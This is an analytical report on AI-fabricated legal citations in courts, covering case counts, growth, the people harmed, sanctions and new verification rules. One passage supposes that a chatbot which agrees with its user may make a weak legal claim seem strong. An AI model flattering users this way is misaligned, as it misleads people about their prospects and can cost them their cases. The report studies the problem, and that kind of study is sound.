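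Counts from other countries differ because people use different definitions. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published Canadian decisions for phrases that judges use when they cannot verify a case, and found 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. In 29 of them the court had not established where the fake cases came from, so some might not meet Charlotin's test. Charlotin's Canadian total in June was still higher, at 173, partly because he also includes misrepresented authorities and had three more months of decisions. Macintosh Zheng is also building a citation checker.

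Charlotin's count for Britain was 59 in June. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list that includes suspected cases. It had reached 76 on 3 September, according to Lee (2026), *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and 100 by 28 October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) explains that the Bureau searched published judgments from 2026 alone. The Bureau's count also included other misuses of AI, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

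People can also misread the data. Straight Arrow's *Where does the most AI legal slop come from?* reported an analysis of Charlotin's database by Laine AI, which sells software for drafting legal documents. The analysis ranked North Dakota first with 109 cases and South Dakota second with 82, ahead of California with 59. The company's founder suggested that market size and the visibility of cases had influenced the result, but it is more likely that someone mistook the court abbreviations "N.D." and "S.D." for states. They usually mean Northern District and Southern District, as in S.D.N.Y., the court that decided Mata. Laine AI also found only 44 cases in federal courts, far below the roughly 720 that UNC Law Library reported from the same database.

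### Is the number still rising?

*AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) recorded 116 cases from 12 countries on 25 May 2025. The total was 712 on 29 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The Omaha public radio station KIOS reported that it had passed 1,200 by early April 2026, and The Straits Times reported about 1,600 cases from 35 countries in June. Demir's 2,203 is the highest figure from October. The exact dates in the table let readers calculate how quickly Charlotin was adding cases.

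| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | | Willison |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill AI |

Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. In April 2026, KIOS reported him as saying the rate was still increasing, but the totals suggest it stayed at about five a day. Perhaps the number of new decisions had leveled off, or five a day is as many as he can handle, since he had said in December that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

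He may also add a case long after it was decided. Of the 2,203 cases listed in October, 1,264 were decided in 2026 and 939 in earlier years. The list had only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so he must have added at least 227 older ones during 2026. The December list had only about three-quarters of the pre-2026 cases he had found by October, and he may find more.

This lag makes the counts for recent months too low. Suppose courts issue 400 relevant decisions every quarter, and the list contains 95% of those from the previous quarter but only 75% of those from the latest. The list will show 380 decisions and then 300, an apparent fall of 21% even though the actual number stayed the same.

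News reports from October 2026 differed on whether the problem was growing. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) described it as accelerating, citing Charlotin's 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, compared with 526 from all of 2025. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reported research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

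Both can be right, because most of the American cases from 2025 came late in the year. Laine AI counted 25 in the first quarter and 249 in the fourth. Six months at the fourth-quarter pace would produce 498 cases, so 574 is an increase of only about 15%. The reported fall in the third quarter could easily be due to the lag, since Keckley's article appeared less than four weeks after the quarter ended. The second-quarter fall is harder to explain that way, because the article appeared nearly four months after that quarter ended. The safest reading is that cases increased very quickly during 2025 and much more slowly, if at all, during 2026.

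### Four reasons for the growth

The number of cases on the list depends on four things:

listed cases = *A* × *E* × *D* × *R*

Here *A* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *E* is the share of those that contain a hallucination, *D* is the share of filings with hallucinations in which someone notices one, and *R* is the share of noticed hallucinations that lead to a decision on the list. If *A* doubles, *D* rises from 20% to 30%, and *R* rises from 40% to 60%, the list grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 4.5, even though AI-assisted filings are no more likely to contain a hallucination than before.

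AI use has certainly increased. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that the share of sampled federal complaints containing AI text tripled between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, American entries involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold, from 14 to 207. If the complaints are a fair guide to lawyers' use of AI, the other three factors together account for a roughly fivefold increase. This estimate is crude because the sample is not limited to complaints by lawyers, and complaints usually cite fewer cases than briefs.

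Newer models put more citations in each document, so the error rate per filing may have risen even where models became more accurate. There is stronger evidence that detection has improved. Opposing lawyers have learned that they can ask to recover the cost of exposing fake cases, and Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that courts are also faulting "non-offending counsel", the lawyers on the other side. Lawyers now have more reason to check an opponent's citations than Avianca's lawyers had in March 2023.

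Whether a noticed error leads to an entry depends on the judge. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which the Seventh Circuit majority merely reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". Judge Hamilton, dissenting, wrote of an "astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions. Without his dissent, the decision might have mentioned the problem only in passing, which would not meet Charlotin's test. Judges probably wrote about fake citations more often after seeing colleagues do so. If they tire of the subject, the count could fall while bad filings keep increasing.

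### The missing denominator

Researchers would need to know how many filings are prepared with AI to calculate how often those filings contain hallucinations. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, instead compares the known cases with roughly 200 million filings of every kind. Charlotin's 1,492 American cases would then amount to about seven per million filings. Clio warns that this calculation leaves out errors nobody caught and includes filings prepared without AI.

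Accounting for these omissions with two guesses, neither obviously unreasonable, raises the rate two-hundredfold. If 5% of the filings involved AI, the rate among them would be about 150 per million. If the list also contained only one in ten of the faulty filings, the rate would be about 1,500 per million, or 0.15%.

The study reported by The Decoder comes closest to showing what share of filings are affected. Its researchers ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, but they did not check the citations. No published study appears to have checked every citation in a random sample of recent filings.

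Such a study would be feasible. Researchers could draw 1,000 briefs at random, extract the citations and look them up automatically. *Citation Lookup API* (2024) describes a free tool for this from Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener. The nonprofit built it after analyzing more than 50 million citations to identify the abbreviations lawyers use. The tool returns the matching decision or indicates that it found none. CourtListener's collection is incomplete, so people would then need to investigate each missing case. If 10 of the 1,000 briefs contained a fabricated case, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Because the researchers would check the citations themselves, the result would not depend on whether an opponent had noticed the error or a judge had written about it. Checking for misrepresented authorities would take longer,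 since someone would have to read the decisions.

*Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting*, a February 2026 Bloomberg Government commentary, proposes mandatory reporting of AI-related sanctions. This would produce a more complete list of the errors that courts punish, but the list would still omit errors that nobody notices.

### Why courts expose the error so well

A fabricated source is more likely to be noticed in court than in most other settings. The opposing side benefits from finding the mistake, and the judge has to decide whether the cited law supports the argument. Either can look up a citation, and if they can't find it, the judge can demand an explanation from whoever signed the filing and may publish the result. By contrast, a consultant who cites an invented report in a private memo may have no reader who is both willing and able to check it. The large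 number of known court cases is therefore weak evidence that AI invents sources more often in law than in other fields.

Even this system catches some errors more easily than others. In a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors, described by Legal Reader, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Because fabricated cases are the easiest to detect, the true share of misrepresentations is probably higher. Opponents also don't always provide a check. The Straits Times reports that both sides cited nonexistent cases in the Mississippi case in which Judge Aycock sanctioned four lawyers.

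### What never reaches the list

Some errors go uncounted even after someone notices them. If a lawyer withdraws or corrects a filing within Rule 11's 21-day grace period, there may be no decision for Charlotin to list. The parties may also settle before the judge rules, or the judge may disregard a fake case without mentioning it. Private arbitration usually leaves no public record.

The database also records little of the money and time lost to these filings. Vaquill AI found a monetary penalty above $1 in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Those amounts include some awards of legal fees, but not the unpaid hours that opponents, judges and clerks spend searching for cases that do not exist. The $5,000 listed for Mata, for example, does not include the work Avianca's lawyers put into searching for Varghese and the other cases.

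## Who bears the harm?

The harm from an invented case is easiest to see in the lawyer who filed it, because courts publish the penalty. Pfefferkorn looked up where each lawyer in her 114 American cases worked, covering cases up to October 2025, and counted 129 law firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers practicing alone and 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, which together make up 90%. Only eleven were larger firms, including Goldberg Segalla, from the Chicago lead paint case, and two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers each.

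These figures do not show that small firms are more careless than large ones. Pfefferkorn says that small and solo practices dominate the profession, but gives no breakdown of it to compare the figures with. Her 90% is a share of firms, in which a firm with 1,000 lawyers counts only once, so it should not be compared with small firms' share of lawyers. The best comparison would be with their share of court filings. If, for example, 95% of American firms had 25 lawyers or fewer but produced only 70% of filings, small practices would be slightly underrepresented in her sample relative to their share of firms, but clearly overrepresented relative to their share of filings. Without the real numbers, we cannot tell whether small practices are overrepresented.

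Pfefferkorn attributed 64 of the cases (56%) to the plaintiff's lawyers and 35 (31%) to the defendant's. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy and family cases. Most lawsuits have both a plaintiff and a defendant, and if the two sides were equally likely to be caught, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But plaintiffs' lawyers may be caught more often without making the error more often. A company with a large law firm or an insurer can afford to check every citation in the other side's brief.

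Her typical offender is a solo or small-firm lawyer who represents a plaintiff and used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT part has the weakest support, since it rests on 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool.

### People without lawyers

Pfefferkorn left self-represented litigants, the larger group, out of her analysis. They had filed the material in 160 of the American cases in the file she downloaded from Charlotin's database, or 58% of the two groups' combined total. By June 2026 their share was about 60%, according to UNC Law Library.

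By a rough comparison, people without lawyers are heavily overrepresented among the known cases. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that they have brought about 17% of federal civil cases since ChatGPT's release. In June, Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases, about 720 of them federal. About 60% of the 1,058, or 635, involved people without lawyers. Even if that included all of the roughly 340 state cases, about 295 federal cases would remain, which is 41% of the federal list. Prisoners may account for part of the gap, because Cohen-Sasson excluded their petitions. Judges also give filings by people without lawyers extra attention, which may expose more errors.

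These litigants have fewer ways to check a citation. Liu and colleagues cite rulings in which courts said such litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. CourtListener is free, but it cannot verify every citation. In one brief, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision as 2019 WL 1396975, a number assigned by Westlaw. On Westlaw, that number leads to a New York case with a different name, which someone without a subscription would struggle to discover. Automated checkers have a similar problem. GPT-5 caught only 53% of the wrong page references that Liu and colleagues planted, and they blame some of their own system's failures on the difficulty of getting page numbers and other citation data.

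Canadians are better off in this respect. Their law societies pay for CanLII, a free website of court decisions from across the country, and Canadian courts number their own decisions, so anyone can look up "2026 QCCS 1360" without a publisher's product. Yet Charlotin's list had 173 Canadian cases in June, or about four per million people, compared with about three in the United States. A free database makes fake cases both easier to avoid and easier to catch, so the Canadian figure may partly reflect better detection. Still, free access has not been enough to make everyone check their citations.

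### How many complaints do people write with AI?

Cohen-Sasson's figures come from records of about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025. Plaintiffs had no lawyer in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and in 16.94% afterwards. The share had been almost flat for years, but after the release it began to climb by about three percentage points a year, with no significant jump at the release itself. It reached 22.3% in the last quarter. The number of cases with lawyers fell by only 3%, and Cohen-Sasson found no clear evidence that people were dropping their lawyers to use AI.

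Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints from CourtListener. All were by self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a broad group of claims under other federal statutes, where self-representation had risen most. Nobody had asked the plaintiffs whether they had used AI, so Cohen-Sasson scored their prose on three traits that earlier research links to AI: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint was "AI-flagged" if its average rank on these traits was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored that high, so Cohen-Sasson measured the increase over that earlier level. The increase came to 13.9% of complaints written without a court form and 4.3% of those on forms, which leave less room for prose.

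The other estimate comes from Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), which analysed the 1,600 complaints that The Decoder reported on. They drew 200 complaints at random for each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share was 1% for 2023, 3.5% for 2024, 10.5% for 2025 and 18% for the first months of 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true value for 2026 could plausibly be between 13% and 24%. The sample also includes complaints by lawyers and has too few by people without lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the archive it came from. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, 18% is too low for complaints as a whole.

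Both studies show an association between AI and self-representation, but neither shows that one caused the other. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so the researchers had no comparable group without it. Shah and Levy do have some suggestive evidence of a causal link. The self-represented share stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then rose in nearly every state. It rose mostly in kinds of case where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely moved in more complex areas such as patents. A change in one state's courts could not easily produce that pattern.

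The flagged complaints did worse in court. Among the free-form cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered. Few cases in either group reached a clear judgment. The flagged plaintiffs won about 3 of 47 and the others about 28 of 333, which is too few to show whether the groups differ.

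The dismissal gap may be exaggerated, because many recent cases were still pending and, as Cohen-Sasson warns, the figures describe only finished cases. Suppose that judges dismiss 60% of complaints within six months and that the other 40% take two years to end. All the finished cases filed a year ago would then be dismissals, compared with 60% of those filed three years ago. AI use kept growing, so flagged complaints are more recent on average and would show a higher dismissal rate even if they were no weaker.

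If the gap is real, one reason may be that AI adds polish and citations when judges are looking for specific facts. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a weak claim seem strong. Invented cases may contribute too, since the flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the rest. But neither study checked whether the cited cases existed, so we cannot tell whether hallucinations caused anyone to lose a claim.

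### What they gain

Shah and Levy's data also contain the best evidence that AI has helped people without lawyers. To avoid counting pending cases, they compared only cases that ended within 180 days and left out any filed too recently to have had that long. The rate of each outcome hardly changed. Judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, settlements went from roughly 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. But the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 because so many more people were filing. If AI brought those people to court, it helped several hundred more of them settle each quarter, although the records do not show what the settlements were worth.

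According to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, the paper hints that AI may be helping people go to court without lawyers, and perhaps helping them win. Levy is more cautious, saying in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is still "very, very, very rare" for people without lawyers to win, and that it is unclear whether people are getting more justice.

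Cohen-Sasson points out that being heard has some value even for people who lose, since they are better off than people who could never bring their complaint to a court. AI can also make an incoherent filing readable. Williams cites reports from judges that the filings are better organized but the arguments are no stronger. Better organization would still help a judge spot a valid claim in a confused story. However, the benefits do not seem to go mainly to the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fee the court waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release.

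Much of this help does not depend on the chatbot citing cases. A federal complaint mainly has to set out plausible facts, so a plaintiff could use AI to organize the story and delete every case it cites. Doing without citations becomes harder when the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the claim and the plaintiff has to respond with legal arguments.

### People who never used the tool

Clients usually have no say in how their lawyer does research. Pfefferkorn notes that some of her cases involved criminal charges or the termination of parental rights, where a client can lose much more than money. A client can also lose a case because of the lawyer's filings, as happened in the Flycatcher case, where the court entered a default judgment. Mata probably lost nothing because of his lawyers' filings, since his claim was too late anyway.

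Opponents must spend time on fake cases. An invented case takes longer to check than a real one, because a lawyer can stop searching for a real case once she finds it. To conclude that a case does not exist, she has to try other spellings, citations and databases. She may still have to answer the argument, in case the judge finds it persuasive without the citation.

Court staff were already getting busier. Shah and Levy found that by the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and scheduled events) per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Much of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per self-represented case also rose by 38%, compared with 23% in cases with lawyers. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* notes that Shah and Levy's paper has not yet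 been peer reviewed. The figures cover all activity in these cases, and nobody has measured how much of it comes from hallucinations.

Judges whose names appear on fake opinions suffer a smaller harm. Anyone who believed the Varghese opinion would have thought three real judges had decided a point of treaty law in a case they never heard. Judge Castel made the lawyers notify those judges.

### Invented cases in real decisions

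The most serious harm comes when a decision-maker relies on an invented case. This happened to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence in Georgia for chasing down and fatally shooting an unarmed driver, Kenneth Herring, after a hit-and-run. When Payne asked for a new trial, Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor assigned to the case, used AI to draft the briefs opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge to sign. Leslie did not check the citations in the briefs. Trial judges often have one side prepare a proposed order, and this judge denied the request in September 2025 in an order that was largely Leslie's work.

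Payne appealed, and the Georgia Supreme Court found nine citations in the order that did not exist or did not support the point. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Chief Justice Nels Peterson questioned Leslie about the citations at the hearing in March 2026. She said she did not believe they had been in her version of the order, which she said had been revised. Nine days later she admitted using AI for both the briefs and the proposed order, and identified twelve more cases in her trial court briefs that did not support her arguments.

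Justice Land (2026) wrote for the court in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* on 5 May that the justices had been "sidetracked" from deciding Payne's appeal. They suspended Leslie from practicing before them for six months, canceled the order, and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written. They did not decide whether Payne should have a new trial. The invented cases do not show that she deserves one, but almost eight months after the original order she was still waiting for a valid ruling.

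The judge in Payne's case received the fake citations from a party, but in a Quebec case they came from the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that a clinic had claimed millions from a public health authority and that the two sides had taken the dispute to him. In August 2025 he rejected the claim, relying on a contract clause that set its own deadline. Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

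Sookman (2026) published translated excerpts of the judgment that show how the judge reached this result. In his own reasoning, Jeanniot had relied on one article, three court decisions and one arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four did not exist. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. One was a CanLII number, which Jeanniot could have looked up for free. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence to conclude that he had used AI. Sheehan answered that in a civil case he only had to find that AI use was more likely than not.

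He annulled the award because parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. Because every authority behind the reasoning was fake, he concluded that Jeanniot had handed the decision over to the program and failed to review the result. He added that a wrong reference or some help with drafting would not always justify annulment. The health authority lost the award it had won, though it had not written it. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

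Nobody knows how many other decisions rest on invented cases. The error has more chances to occur as judges adopt AI, and Williams cites a survey in which 30% of 112 federal judges said they had used it for legal research. The error is worse when a judge or arbitrator makes it than when a lawyer does, because no opponent reads the draft before it becomes a decision. The losing side may find the fake case afterwards, but must then pay for an appeal or a court challenge.

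### How legal databases show invented cases

Even a judge who exposes a fake case can help spread it. Castel attached the invented Varghese opinion to his ruling in Mata, with a watermark to warn readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis copied the opinion's text into their databases with the ruling and turned the fake opinion's citations into links. UNC Law Library reports that within a few days both companies had added a disclaimer and replaced the text with an image, which users can read but cannot search or click on.

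Both companies now put a warning at the top of decisions that discuss invented citations. They leave the citations in because they are part of the court's text, but try not to link them. Sometimes a fake case name has still been linked to the real case at the same volume and page. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a new warning symbol to prevent such links, and planned to tell users what was wrong with each suspect citation.

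The warnings work best when a court has already recognized the problem. If a judge unknowingly adopts an invented case, as Payne's trial judge apparently did, the decision gives an editor no reason to add a warning. Lawyers who find the case cited there may reasonably assume the judge had read it. Varghese has not spread in this way. By June 2026, UNC Law Library had found it in only one other court's decision, a Fifth Circuit ruling that disciplined a lawyer and mentioned it as an example of the danger.

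## What have courts and bar regulators done, and has it deterred anyone?

Judges could punish lawyers for citing nonexistent cases long before ChatGPT, so Castel needed no new rule in *Mata*. In 2024 the Second Circuit, the appeals court above him, held in *Park v. Kim* that Rule 11 requires lawyers at the very least to read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid. Looking up a citation meets only part of that duty. Katherine Polk Failla, another Manhattan trial judge, later quoted that holding in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

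Professional bodies also began by applying existing duties to AI. The American Bar Association (ABA), which writes model rules of conduct for states to adopt, issued Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that it was the ABA's first formal ethics opinion on AI and that it calls for human oversight and fact-checking. The opinion covers competence, confidentiality, communication, candor, supervision and fees, according to Esquire Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is only advice, because the states, not the ABA, license and discipline lawyers.

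In June 2025, the High Court in London decided two cases together in Ayinde v. Haringey. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions. In the other, 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court held that guidance alone was not enough and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps. It listed its powers, which ranged from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. It took a middle course and referred the lawyers to their regulators.

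### How one client lost its case

Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue shows how severely an American judge may punish fabricated citations. In June 2025, Steven Feldman (not Adam Feldman, who studied sanctions cases) filed a brief for Affable, one of several companies that Flycatcher was suing over trademarks. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. Two days later, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check his next draft, then falsely claimed to have already told the judge about the errors. MacMull told her himself.

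Failla ordered Feldman to explain. In his response, he invoked the scribes of ancient Assyria and argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in Mata. He included a quotation that he attributed to Castel's ruling, but it came from an article on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Chicago lead paint case. Failla warned him in July that new technology did not excuse him from verifying cases. In August he filed another brief, citing a nonexistent Himmelstein v. Comcast in place of a real New York decision that he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit. Under oath, he said that he had run his first brief through three rounds of AI review and had not fully checked the citations himself. He knew of a library where he could use Westlaw or Lexis, but said he had not had time to go.

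On 5 February 2026, Failla struck Affable's papers and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defense. She weighed five factors: bad faith, harm to others, repetition, failure to correct the errors, and the likelihood of more. On 9 October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's fees and costs, as National Law Review (2026) reports. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practiced alone and had limited means. At MacMull's rate of $575 an hour, the fees he requested work out to about 73 hours, including time spent on the fee request.

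### Should a client lose for its lawyer's conduct?

Failla relied on Link v. Wabash Railroad, a 1962 Supreme Court decision that holds parties responsible for their lawyers' conduct. The rule is reasonable, since Affable chose Feldman and its opponents should not bear the consequences of what he did. It also stops clients from benefiting when a lawyer's tactics work and disowning the lawyer when they fail.

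But Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter a repetition, and Affable did not write the briefs. Failla wrote that she had considered whether a lesser sanction would be enough, but she did not explain why removing Feldman from the case would not have been. Removal would have stopped him from filing anything else for Affable. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming removed a lawyer from a case for a brief that cited nonexistent cases, and fined him $3,000, according to Mondaq's *Judges Across The Country Make Clear* (2025). Failla's opinion records warnings to Feldman that his client might lose, but none that she sent to Affable directly. A client who is warned and keeps the lawyer anyway has much less reason to complain.

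The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable could presumably sue Feldman for malpractice. Affable would normally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result. Even then, it might struggle to collect unless Feldman was insured, because Judge Failla had found that his means were limited. On the facts in her opinion, removing Feldman and giving Affable a deadline to hire another lawyer looks like the fairer first step.

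### What usually happens

Default judgments are rare, and only 27% of the American entries involving lawyers in Vaquill AI's analysis carried a monetary penalty. KSAT's *Appeals court flags AI-generated fake cases in San Antonio ISD lawsuit* (2026) reports that, in a Texas school discipline case, an appeals court found that four of the eight decisions a lawyer cited appeared to be AI inventions. The court warned him and his firm but let the appeal continue. Wilkins, who had asked Claude to correct its own quotations, paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times. The judge still granted part of his motion.

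Sugar (2026), in the law firm newsletter *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, argues that sanctions are becoming more frequent and more severe. Yet his examples from August 2026 are a $1,500 fine with a public reprimand and a $3,500 fine with a referral to the state bar. He also cites a New York appeals court that imposed $5,000 for 23 fabricated authorities across five filings, the same amount Castel imposed for six fake decisions in 2023. The largest penalties have increased, but a few large ones do not show that the typical penalty has. Straight Arrow News, for example, reports that the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations.

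Courts can be more lenient with people who don't have lawyers. In Harber v. HMRC, a 2023 British tax case, a woman representing herself cited nine invented decisions. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were fake or how to check them. It imposed no penalty for the citations, although she lost her appeal on its merits.

For lawyers, the outcome depends heavily on what they do after someone spots the error. According to Adam Feldman's findings, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, serious consequences in his sample were much more common when lawyers misled the court, blamed others or repeated the error, and markedly less common when they promptly admitted it. Nearly every incident in which the false material mattered greatly to the case also brought a serious consequence. Candor may not fully explain the lighter outcomes, since lawyers with smaller errors may find it easier to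 confess. If it does, leniency gives lawyers more reason to admit errors than to check their citations before filing.

### New rules

Some judges and local courts added requirements of their own, usually in standing orders that apply to every case before them. The two common types are disclosure orders, which require people to state whether they used AI, and certification orders, which require them to vouch that they checked the result. Sugar puts the number of court orders on AI in filings at 797, but he may have confused this with the number of decisions that had a Westlaw warning about suspect citations in June, which was also 797.

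The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers and unrepresented parties to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed the output, but it declined to adopt the rule in June 2024. The court instead reminded lawyers of their existing duties and cited the wrong rule for those duties. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* explains that the court apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on lawyer discipline, but dropped a digit and cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals.

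From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit, by contrast, will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they do not comply, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or order them to pay.

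The Florida Supreme Court adopted a single statewide rule in *In re* (2026). It called the local orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they had created. It amended the rule on signatures so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", and it barred lower courts from imposing their own disclosure or certification requirements. The amended rule took effect on 15 June, before the comment period ended in August. Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit had already withdrawn its own order on 1 June, in *Admin Order 26-24* (2026).

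Texas has proposed something similar. Under the Texas Supreme Court's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone signing a filing would vouch that they had verified its accuracy, including that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, a judge would have to try lesser sanctions or explain why they would not be enough. Failla gave no detailed explanation of this kind. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, but its official list of orders (Texas Supreme Court, 2026) showed only the preliminary approval as of 22 September, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October.

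The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the rule on honesty towards courts, saying that lawyers must verify the authorities they cite. The rules govern lawyers' conduct, so the change would not cover people who represent themselves. The state's Supreme Court had asked the bar in August 2025 to consider such changes. A second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and the amendments remained a proposal.

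| Measure | Status | Who must comply | What they must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida rule 2.515 | In force since 15 June 2026 | Anyone who signs a filing | Authorities exist and the citations are accurate |
| Texas rule 13 | Preliminary approval only, as of 22 September 2026 | Anyone who signs a filing | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| California rule 3.3, new comment | Proposal; comments closed 6 August 2026 | Lawyers | Authorities are real, accurate and not taken out of context |
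| Tenth Circuit rule | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Lawyers and unrepresented parties | A human has verified all authorities and quotations |

### Do the new rules add anything?

Critics say these rules repeat what lawyers already have to do. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "a bit surreal" that Florida needed a written rule that cited authorities must exist. Midpage's *Comments on California's proposed AI rule* points out that courts punished lawyers for fake and mischaracterized cases long before ChatGPT, because the duty covers every citation, whatever its source. Midpage is right about the duty, though it sells legal research tools and has an interest in rules that do not single out AI.

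The Florida text does differ from Rule 11, though. Rule 11 covers what a signer believes after a reasonable inquiry, and judges in the Second Circuit must find bad faith before they penalize a lawyer on their own initiative. Florida's rule also uses the words "knowledge, information, and belief", but it applies them only to the promise that the document has good grounds, not to the promise that the authorities exist. Read literally, the rule makes citing a fake case a violation even if the signer honestly believed the case was real, so a judge would not need to assess explanations like Schwartz's or Steven Feldman's. That reading would also cover an honest slip such as the Fifth Circuit's missing digit, but the rule says only that judges "may" impose sanctions, which should protect people who make small mistakes.

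Disclosure requirements are harder to defend than certification requirements. A lawyer who uses AI to fix grammar would have to report it, while one who copies an outdated citation from an old brief would not. Some people also do not know they are using AI, like a Louisiana lawyer who did not realize her Westlaw subscription included it. The burden is heaviest for people without lawyers, who must find each judge's order and then check cases without a commercial database. One such litigant in Connecticut consulted four AI platforms, according to Sugar, and still filed four fabricated citations.

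Supporters can reply that people without lawyers are also the least likely to know Rule 11, so a plain statement when they sign may be the only warning they see. Disclosure also helps opponents decide which filings to check first. Neither argument requires every judge to issue a different order. A uniform promise like Florida's gives the warning without asking about AI, though it does not help filers keep the promise. Courts could help by putting a free citation lookup on the page where people file.

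### Has any of this deterred anyone?

When Willison wrote about Mata in 2023, he hoped the story would spread and "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In May 2025 he called this naive, noting that 20 of the 116 cases then on Charlotin's list were from that month. The story had spread, at least among judges. Other courts had cited Mata at least 265 times by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library. Steven Feldman also knew about the case, because he misquoted it in his own defense.

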